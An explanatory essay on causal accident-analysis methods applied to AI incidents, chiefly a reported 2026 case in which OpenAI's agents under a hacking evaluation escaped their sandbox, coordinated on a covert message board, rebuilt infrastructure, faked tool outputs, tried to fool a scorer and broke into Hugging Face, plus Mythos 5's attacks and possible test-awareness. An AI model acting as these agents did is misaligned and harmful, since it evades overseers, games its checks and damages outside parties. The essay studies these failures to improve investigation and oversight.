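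Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes how people under pressure to save money and effort keep adjusting the way they work, which over time moves the whole organisation towards the edge of what is safe. Decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable all contributed to the capsizing of a ferry off Zeebrugge in 1987, and each decision-maker saw only one department's part of the problem.

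To show such contributions, investigators draw a layered accident map, or AcciMap. Its rows run from government through regulators, the company, its managers and its staff to the hazardous process. According to HPOG's *Introduction to AcciMap*, investigators first fill in the immediate physical, process and human causes at the bottom, then work through them one at a time.

### Accidents as failures of control

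Leveson objects that the layered model Rasmussen developed with Inge Svedung still puts a chain of events in each layer and assumes a root cause. Her alternative, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats safety as a control problem. In STAMP, valves, supervisors and regulators are all controllers, and an accident happens when they fail to keep a system within safe limits.

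*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Nancy Leveson's ideas to AI and lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act on the system, a way to observe it, and an accurate model of how it works. At Bhopal, staff stopped logging the tank's temperature, so they could no longer observe the tank properly. Accidents often happen when a controller's model no longer matches reality.

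Leveson's method for investigating accidents is called Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). Joel Parker Henderson, in *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, summarises her handbook in five steps:

1. Define the system, the loss, the hazard and the limits that would have prevented it, and record the events without blaming anyone.
2. Draw the existing controls for this hazard and show who or what operates them.
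3. Work out what each controller contributed and why its actions seemed right at the time.
4. Look for flaws in the whole arrangement, such as poor communication, economic pressure or gradual change.
5. Recommend changes, make someone responsible for each, and check whether they work.

In course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the third step is to identify each controller's responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the context, and any errors in its model of the situation.

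Leveson's criticism applies to chains, but a causal graph need not be a chain. It can include a variable for whether anyone had the authority to stop the work. A larger difference is that CAST can reveal that a control was missing but doesn't estimate how much it would have helped, so the analyst still has to ask what would happen if somebody added it.

### Drawing the boundary around an AI system

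Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test environment and damages somebody else's system. Each approach includes a different set of causes:

| Approach | Where the investigation would stop |
|---|---|
| Rasmussen's stop rule | The first familiar fault with a known repair, such as a flaw in the test software |
| Accident map | Company policy, regulation and law, reached by working upwards from the agent's actions |
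| STAMP and CAST | Everyone who could have enforced a limit on the agent, including people who took no part in the events |

A narrower boundary is common in machine learning. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) traces unsafe outputs back to weaknesses in the trained model, and those weaknesses to its training data or design. This is enough for deciding how to improve the model, but not for explaining why a company kept running it after an alarm.

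Dobbe recommends including the accident conditions that a system's designers can control, and then looking at the institutions responsible for the rest. STAMP can therefore find a cause that does not appear among the events, such as a decision that nobody was responsible for making. An accident map could also show it, but only if someone working upwards from the events thought to ask about it.

### The Hugging Face incident

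OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August 2026 about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The company had been using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from an internal store. They used the store to leave messages for one another and eventually to reach the internet.

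- **12–13 May:** During training, an agent left a note in the store asking for a file that its task needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own.
- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet. Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run and the message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
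- **4–6 July:** Heavy agent activity brought the store down. Responders found that agents had taken control of it, rebuilt it, removed a login that many research jobs shared, and closed the weak points they had found.
- **7 July:** The evaluations resumed.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **19–20 July:** Another alarm led OpenAI to stop the evaluations and connect them with the break-in, which Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

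The repair of 5–6 July is a good example of Rasmussen's stop rule. Responders found a familiar cause, a software flaw combined with a shared login, and they knew how to fix it. The agents then got out through a different flaw.

An example with invented numbers shows why such repairs achieve so little. Suppose a test environment has ten weak points and the agents have a 20% chance of finding each one during an evaluation. They escape in 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of evaluations, and repairing one weak point lowers this only to 87%. Training the agents to be half as likely to find and use each weak point lowers it to 65%. If the agents and weak points stay the same but a monitor stops nine in ten escapes before they do damage, harm occurs in about 9% of evaluations.

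### Which changes would have prevented it

OpenAI's report contains several candidate causes of the July attack on Hugging Face. The table separates their effects on that attack from their effects on break-ins to outside systems by agents under test in general.

| Change | Prevents this event? | Prevents this kind of event? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tasks that no model had solved | Probably | In part |
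| Stop rewarding persistence that goes out of bounds | Probably | Probably more than any other change to training here |
| Remove the shared login in July | No | No |
| Train the research model without the message channel | Possibly | In part |
| Stop the run on 27 June, then restart after repairs | Probably not | No |
| Keep the evaluations closed after 7 July | Yes | Only while they stay closed |

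These are judgements about what would have happened, since OpenAI has not reported rerunning the incident with one cause removed.

Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other, since (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47. This is strong evidence that difficulty mattered, but agents working on unsolved tasks also had more time to stray from them, because they never finished. Removing the unsolved tasks would not prevent similar events elsewhere, since any large collection of tasks is likely to include some that are broken or too hard.

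OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but two outside organisations gave a different account of their motive. METR, which evaluates AI models, and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that the agents could already produce the answer to any task. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could convince it they had earned the answer honestly. If so, unsolved tasks better explain why the agents began to cheat than why they attacked Hugging Face, and the causal graph also needs a node for the scorer.

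OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. But persistence also makes agents useful on long tasks. A better variable is whether training rewards success by forbidden means. In one training task, an agent had to give a post a particular time, but the interface did not allow it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Such out-of-bounds behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

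That is a plausible cause of the whole class of events, including the agents' search for a way round the July repairs. The only evidence, though, is a trend within a training run, which could also arise because more capable agents find more ways round an obstacle. A fork experiment that withheld the reward for forbidden solutions in one branch would separate the effect of reward from the effect of skill.

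Responders had removed the shared login from new research jobs before the attack on Hugging Face began, and the attack still happened. But if OpenAI had never issued the login, the agents might not have built their first message board in May, and the research model might have learned something different. The table's "No" therefore applies only to removing the login in July.

**The message channel.** The research model trained while the channel was open, and agents running it set up a new board after responders had rebuilt the store. As with the goblins, removing something from the environment did not undo what the model had already learned in training. OpenAI thinks agents first generalised from training with an official collaboration tool, and that rewards then strengthened the habit of communicating unofficially. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed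 fairly flat while its more serious forms rose sharply. Closing the channel earlier might therefore have made later communication less harmful without preventing it. The agent that left the note on 12 May apparently got the idea without an existing board.

Stopping the run on 27 June would probably have led to the same repairs and restart a little earlier, unless the pause had also prompted somebody to ask why the agents were cooperating. The attack came just after the restart on 7 July, so keeping the evaluations closed would have prevented it. Neither decision changed the model, which could have behaved the same way in another evaluation.

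The environment in which the agents ran is another cause, and it has better experimental support. In preliminary experiments with an evaluation built after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the software and system prompt it uses in its products. The experiments changed the software and prompt together. Some risk would remain even with a reduction of that size. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredfold cut would leave seven if each agent decided independently. Because agents recruited one another, the true number could be zero or far more than seven. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot tell what limits the prompt set.

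### Treating the decisions as controls

An analyst using CAST would ask what each group knew in connection with the alarm of 27 June. The on-call staff knew about the message board. They may have thought that an attack-like alarm was normal during a test of hacking skills, though OpenAI does not explain their reasoning. In early July, leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or grasp its significance. Yet an internal team had seen it in May, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also emphasises, and the responders had found it in June.

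The causal graph should therefore include a variable for whether such observations reached someone who could stop the work:

- message board → observations by staff → leaders' knowledge → decision to resume → attack

Repairing the causal link between observations and leaders' knowledge is a better way to prevent this kind of event than changing the advice of 27 June, because it affects every later decision and not just one.

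OpenAI's plan does target that arrow. The most serious alerts will page responders at any hour, and OpenAI expects teams to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also deciding who has the authority to stop an evaluation. Its explanation is weakest on CAST's fourth step, because the company doesn't say what pressures, if any, favoured resuming on 7 July. If there was pressure to finish the evaluations quickly, new alerts alone would not remove it.

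### The death in Tempe

An investigation that reaches particular people can easily turn into a search for someone to blame. A University of York team separated causation from blame when it modelled the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A test car from Uber's self-driving division hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The software kept changing its classification of her and lost track of her path each time, so its warning came late. The safety driver, who was meant to take over in an emergency, was not paying attention.

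In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) distinguish four kinds of responsibility. Causal responsibility means contributing to an outcome, and role responsibility means having a duty that comes with a job. Legal responsibility can bring punishment or an order to pay compensation, while moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame. They link each actor to a decision, action or omission, then mark failures with words such as "late", "missing" or "insufficient".

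| Finding | Actor | Causal contribution? | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive driving | Safety driver | Yes | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Little monitoring of the driver's attention | Uber | Yes | Not tested |
| Automatic braking switched off | Uber | Yes | Not tested |
| Poor analysis of risks | Uber | Yes | Not tested |
| Weak government oversight | Regulators and lawmakers | Yes | None |

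Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil claim out of court. The person nearest the accident took the criminal blame, although the company's failures had made her job harder. Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a human operator who absorbs blame for the behaviour of an AI system. The software also helped cause the accident, but they do not treat it as capable of moral or legal responsibility.

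In their model, Ryan and colleagues hold Uber morally responsible for its poor safety culture, but treat the weak risk analysis only as a cause, because staff had worked under heavy pressure and the company had discouraged them from raising concerns. They admit that such judgements may be highly subjective.

Applying this approach to OpenAI would mean listing the on-call staff's advice as a possible contributing cause, without implying that they deserved blame, and then asking whose role included stopping an evaluation because the agents were misbehaving. OpenAI added an escalation procedure for such cases only after the incident, so that role may have been missing rather than insufficient. The legal consequences are still undecided, and Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company.

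### Hindsight, stopping points and convenient evidence

The alarm of 27 June may not have seemed an obvious reason to stop among the other alarms that week, although it does now that we know about the attack. Henderson lists "should have", "could have" and "if only" as signs of hindsight bias. OpenAI used one of these phrases when it admitted that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

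Analysts using CAST try to avoid the bias by asking why an action seemed reasonable at the time, which helps but can also excuse almost anything. A better test is to judge a rule by its results over many alarms. If, hypothetically, 100 similar alarms occur each year and one precedes a serious attack, pausing an hour for each would take 100 hours, which seems worthwhile. Pausing a week for each would make the evaluations impossible. OpenAI's 30-minute rule looks sensible on this test, provided false alarms are not so common that staff begin to dismiss them, as people did at Bhopal, where the siren went off 20 to 30 times a week.

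The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The company expanded that monitoring after learning what the agents had done, so catching this incident is an easy test. A fairer test would use incidents the monitor's designers had not seen and also count false alarms.

Critics can also call any stopping point arbitrary. An investigator who includes OpenAI's managers could also include its investors, its competitors and the lawmakers who had set no rules for such tests. Leveson, in *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*, wanted "less subjective" explanations, but investigators using her approach still have to choose where to stop. It is also unclear whether investigators using these methods would agree with one another. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2024) points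 out that little was known about how reliably people apply AcciMap, CAST and similar methods, despite their growing popularity.

The reply is that, as with the lost folder, the causes to include depend on who will use the answer. Competition between companies may have encouraged a quick restart, but OpenAI's engineers can treat it as fixed, because OpenAI cannot remove it and can still require a pause. A legislator deciding whether to require pauses across the industry cannot treat competition as fixed. The reply is less convincing when a company sets the limits of its own investigation, because the company may call a cause uncontrollable when it is only expensive to change.

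The objection about convenient evidence is the hardest to answer. Rasmussen observed that workers almost never follow rules exactly, so after an accident investigators can easily find someone who broke one. In Tempe, the driver's inattention was much easier to establish than the effect of the company's culture. AI agents leave even more evidence than drivers do, because they write out much of their reasoning. OpenAI reviewed millions of records of its models' behaviour and could chart how that behaviour changed during training, but its report covers the decision to resume on 7 July in a single sentence. The amount of evidence about a cause is a poor guide to how much it mattered.

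CAST offers a partial remedy because an investigator has to fill in the same details for every controller, and a blank entry shows where to look next. Henderson also advises making investigators independent of the managers involved. METR and Redwood were independent, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left the alarm of 27 June and the model's training outside their scope. To test the management causes, an independent investigator needs the messages, meeting notes and instructions from the days before the restart, as well as the agents' logs.

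## What can be concluded without the training records

Most people who investigate a harmful AI system have less access than METR and Redwood Research, which worked inside OpenAI's offices. They have the system's published outputs, perhaps paid access to run it, and whatever the developer chose to disclose. They cannot read the training data or retrain the model without a suspected reward. They can still answer some questions firmly, but can only give a range for others.

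### Keeping an unmeasured cause in the graph

When an investigator has no data on training, it is better to keep it in the graph as an unobserved node (often drawn as a dashed circle), along with its arrows. Leaving out the arrow from training to the behaviour amounts to an unchecked claim that different training would not have changed the behaviour.

Training affects a deployed model's behaviour only through its weights, so an outsider doesn't need the training records to answer questions about that model. An outsider who can run it can measure what a clearer prompt or a stricter permission would do, but not how much a particular change to training would help.

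The invented model with the faulty reward does harm in 6.7% of tasks. An outsider can test clearer instructions and find that they lower this rate by 3.7 percentage points, but can't test a sound reward. If we assume only that a sound reward would not add harm, retraining with it would lower the rate by between 0 and 6.7 points. Since 3.7 lies inside that range, the outsider can't tell which repair would reduce harm more.

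If another developer's model does harm in 1.5% of the same tasks, then some way of training a model does 5.2 percentage points better, which is a larger improvement than clearer instructions give. This doesn't show that the reward should be changed, because the two models differ in many ways. The comparison also fails if the other model does less harm only because it is too weak to finish the tasks. But a wide range of possible effects can still settle a decision if every value in it is better than the alternative, or every value is worse.

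Unlike an error bar, the range for retraining would not narrow with another 10,000 runs of the model. Those runs would make the 6.7% estimate more precise, but the missing information is about a model that nobody has trained.

### What past behaviour settles about new situations

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives such ranges for an AI that someone has observed in one setting and wants to use in another. It builds on methods that James Robins, Charles Manski and Judea Pearl published between 1989 and 1999. The paper assumes that the AI chooses whatever it expects to work best, according to an internal model of cause and effect that matches reality in the setting where it was observed. The observer sees the circumstances, actions and results, but not the model.

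In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients fall into five equally common types, which the observer cannot tell apart.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Does A work? | Does B work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Level 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Level 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Level 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Level 0 | No | No |

A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI prefers B. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at level 1.

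Patients of types 1 and 4 were already at level 1, so their results carry over. Nobody has seen the other three types, who make up 60% of patients, at that level, and each treatment might work for all of them or for none. A's success rate therefore lies between 20% and 80%, and B's between 40% and 100%. B's advantage could be anything from −40 points (40 − 80) to +80 points (100 − 20), so the observer cannot tell which treatment the AI would now choose. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal pictures that fit every past observation equally well, one in which B is 60 points better and one in which A is 40 points better.

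Let p be the share of past cases that already had the new condition, and g the gap between the two actions that those cases contribute. As long as the action doesn't affect the condition, the true gap lies between

g − (1 − p) and g + (1 − p)

Past behaviour is enough to make the choice only when g is larger than 1 − p, which means that most of the past has to look like the future. Here p is 0.4 and g is 0.2, so past behaviour is not enough. In the extreme case p is 0, as it is for Déletang and colleagues' agent A when there is a left-hand pill on grass.

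The range grows as the assumptions weaken:

| What the observer can assume | B's advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| The AI knows the treatments' effects exactly, and the drug fixes blood pressure at level 1 | −40 to +80 |
| The same, but the AI's beliefs may be off by up to 10 points | −55 to +88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with at least 90% of the good outcomes | −64 to +82 |
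| The AI moves to a population where 90% of patients are at level 1, for unknown reasons | −55 to +100 |
| Something about blood pressure will change, and nobody knows what | −100 to +100 |

Releasing a chatbot to the public seems closer to the last row than to the first. Watching the AI in more settings narrows the range, and so does knowing something about the causal structure. Training records would help because they show what the model did in many settings that an outsider never saw. Without them, the best substitute is to test the model in conditions as close as possible to its intended use.

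The theory assumes that an AI has stable preferences, which can lead it to overstate what an observer can conclude. Mythos 5, for example, was much less likely to obey a reminder after a few more turns of its own activity. The theory is also too strict in giving weight to every internal picture that fits the data, however strange. Someone who knows how similar models usually turn out can reasonably think one end of the range more likely.

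Questions about motive are harder to answer. Bellot and colleagues prove that if an AI's choices affect people of different groups, observing its behaviour can never show that it meant to treat them unfairly, because the same behaviour always fits some internal model of the world in which it intended to be fair.

### What METR asked for

On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal called *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Two months earlier, METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from several companies acted against their users' intentions.

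The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the questions investigators would try to answer. Some are about the behaviour itself: which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The rest are about the root cause: whether particular RL runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address whatever caused it.

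Past behaviour is least useful for working out how the models would behave in other circumstances, so METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves. To answer the root-cause questions, investigators need access to training data and, ideally, ablations, which involve retraining the model without part of the data. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that investigators could publish basic facts sooner by doing a narrower one.

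### The inquiry at OpenAI

A day later, METR agreed terms with OpenAI for an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The table compares their access with the proposal.

| Access METR proposed | What it can reveal | What the investigators had |
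|---|---|---|
| Complete transcripts | The order of events and the agents' stated reasons | About 1,300, nearly all from 7 July onwards |
| Running the models involved | How the behaviour changes with the prompt, tools or stakes | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the agents, but not the research model that supplied the rest |
| Interviews with staff | Decisions, and how staff put the records together | Conversations with nine researchers |
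| Classifiers run over training data | How often similar acts occurred in training | Outside the agreed questions |
| Ablations | Whether particular data caused the behaviour | Outside the agreed questions |

The permitted period, 26 June to 13 July, included the alarm of 27 June, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and OpenAI's handling of the incident was out of scope. The seven agreed questions covered the models, their prompts, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the ExploitGym test had contributed. OpenAI requested the last question, the only one directly about a cause outside the agents. Nobody asked how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

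Within those limits, much of what happened is clear from the transcripts. About 1,200 agents used the message board. They had worked out correct answers but didn't simply submit them, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' attempts to fool this nonexistent check. Outsiders could identify the agents' false belief, a cause close to the act, without any training records.

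They could not find out why the agents cooperated so readily. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have taken requests on the board as instructions. Investigating this was out of scope, which leaves an unobserved node:

- collaboration training (unobserved) → weights
- weights, requests on the board → joining the attack

OpenAI's own report also connects the message boards to collaboration training, but METR did not see that report before publication and was not responsible for checking it.

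The sample also limits what can be concluded. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had used the board. METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, but measuring how much an impossible task raised the risk would require comparing them with agents that never looked. More than 90% of the agents already established on the board joined the attack, so there was little variation among them to explain.

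The transcripts were also imperfect records. At least 96 contained tool outputs that the agents had faked, though METR saw only small tests of the technique. There was so much text that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Sol had also taken part in the attack, so its habits may have influenced both the events and the account of them.

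OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise, but one removed passage described how the main model was trained and used. METR also admits that some judgement calls in drafting were affected by its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders, though it stands by its findings. None of this makes the report unreliable on what the agents did, but readers who want to know what training contributed have to rely on OpenAI.

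### Anthropic's incidents, and the UK study

Anthropic has given METR broader terms for investigating its own incidents. METR may see transcripts from outside the incident periods, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. As of 23 November 2026, METR's list of publications included no report from the investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that METR's November report on Anthropic concerns AI research and is separate from the investigation.

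Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set with internet access that contained the fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission while assembling material for METR under the agreement. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute had a different kind of access, because it was running Mythos 5 when the model attacked a real software project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulated replicas of the test and direct questions, which anyone with access to the model could do. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar but weaker results, so a mistake specific to Anthropic's training probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.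 These results don't show whether the cause is a training practice that several companies share or some feature of the test.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training improved them or because they recognised that they were being evaluated. In Anthropic's simulated security exercise, Opus 5's rate of severe harm was 51 percentage points lower than Mythos 5's. The improvement outside tests could be anywhere from zero, if Opus 5's restraint came entirely from recognising a test, to the full 51 points, if recognition played no part. The range is wider if believing in a simulation also makes models more reckless, as it may have done with Mythos 5. More runs of the same exercise would not narrow the range.

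### Working from public reports

Before companies published investigations like these, outsiders had little beyond news stories. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) tried to learn what they could from such stories, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm. They contrasted AI with aviation, where the law has long required incident reports that include findings about causes.

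One scheme describes each AI incident by the system's goal, its methods and its technical failures. Outsiders nearly always know the goal and can often find out the methods, but identifying the failures takes expert judgement. Labellers therefore mark each entry as known or only potential, which is a simple way to report a range.

For Grok's antisemitic posts, a labeller could record the goal and the method right away. The failure they recorded would depend on whether they believed xAI, which blamed old instructions, or Musk, who blamed the underlying model. An accurate entry would list both explanations as potential. Company statements also change. A labeller relying on Anthropic's July account of the PyPI attack would have recorded an operational failure, and that label would have been out of date by September.

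Outsiders can also miss the main cause because they cannot see it. The people who traced the goblins to Tumblr or to engineers' slang had reasonable evidence for where the words came from, but they could not see the reward that made the words more frequent. Counting the labels in a database has the same weakness, because most incidents may be labelled "bad input" simply because reporters can see inputs easily. In their framework, Ezell and colleagues ask for logs and change records partly to fill this gap.

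### What reporting deadlines ask for

Laws now require some of these reports, and they set short deadlines.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | What it requires about causes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm |
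| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (voluntary) | 2 to 15 days, with a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | The chain of events and a root-cause analysis, including inputs and failed safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No analysis: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved |
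| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | No analysis: a similarly short description |

Article 73 concerns the causal link between the AI system and the harm, not why the system behaved as it did, so a provider could prove that link without knowing anything about the training. The European code goes further, but the factors it lists are inputs and safeguards, which are causally close to the behaviour. SB 53 allows but does not require a developer to amend its report later.

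In 72 hours, a team can read the logs, find the prompt and check the permissions, but it cannot train a second model to test whether training contributed. A report written on that schedule will therefore tend to name something like a misconfigured sandbox as the cause, even if everyone is trying to be thorough.

Anthropic had no legal deadline, but it says that its wish to disclose the incidents quickly constrained its early analysis, and it replaced its first diagnosis 41 days later. UK AISI first published an account of events and immediate steps. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) followed in October, almost three months after the incident. Both organisations chose to keep investigating, but a developer with less interest in the answer could have stopped after filing a short description.

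There is still a good case for the short deadlines. Other companies may have the same hole in their test environments, and the nearest cause is the right one to report to help them close it. The danger is that no further report follows. A second report, due after some months, could cover training, and the first could list the causes that nobody has yet varied.

Evidence also has to be preserved until the second report. Until a provider has informed the authorities, Article 73 forbids it to alter the system in ways that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects the system from tampering but does not guarantee that investigators can use it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted research access to it. This was a sensible precaution for a model that had just attacked another company, and encryption presumably preserves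 the weights. But it prevented METR from rerunning the model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't rerun it either.
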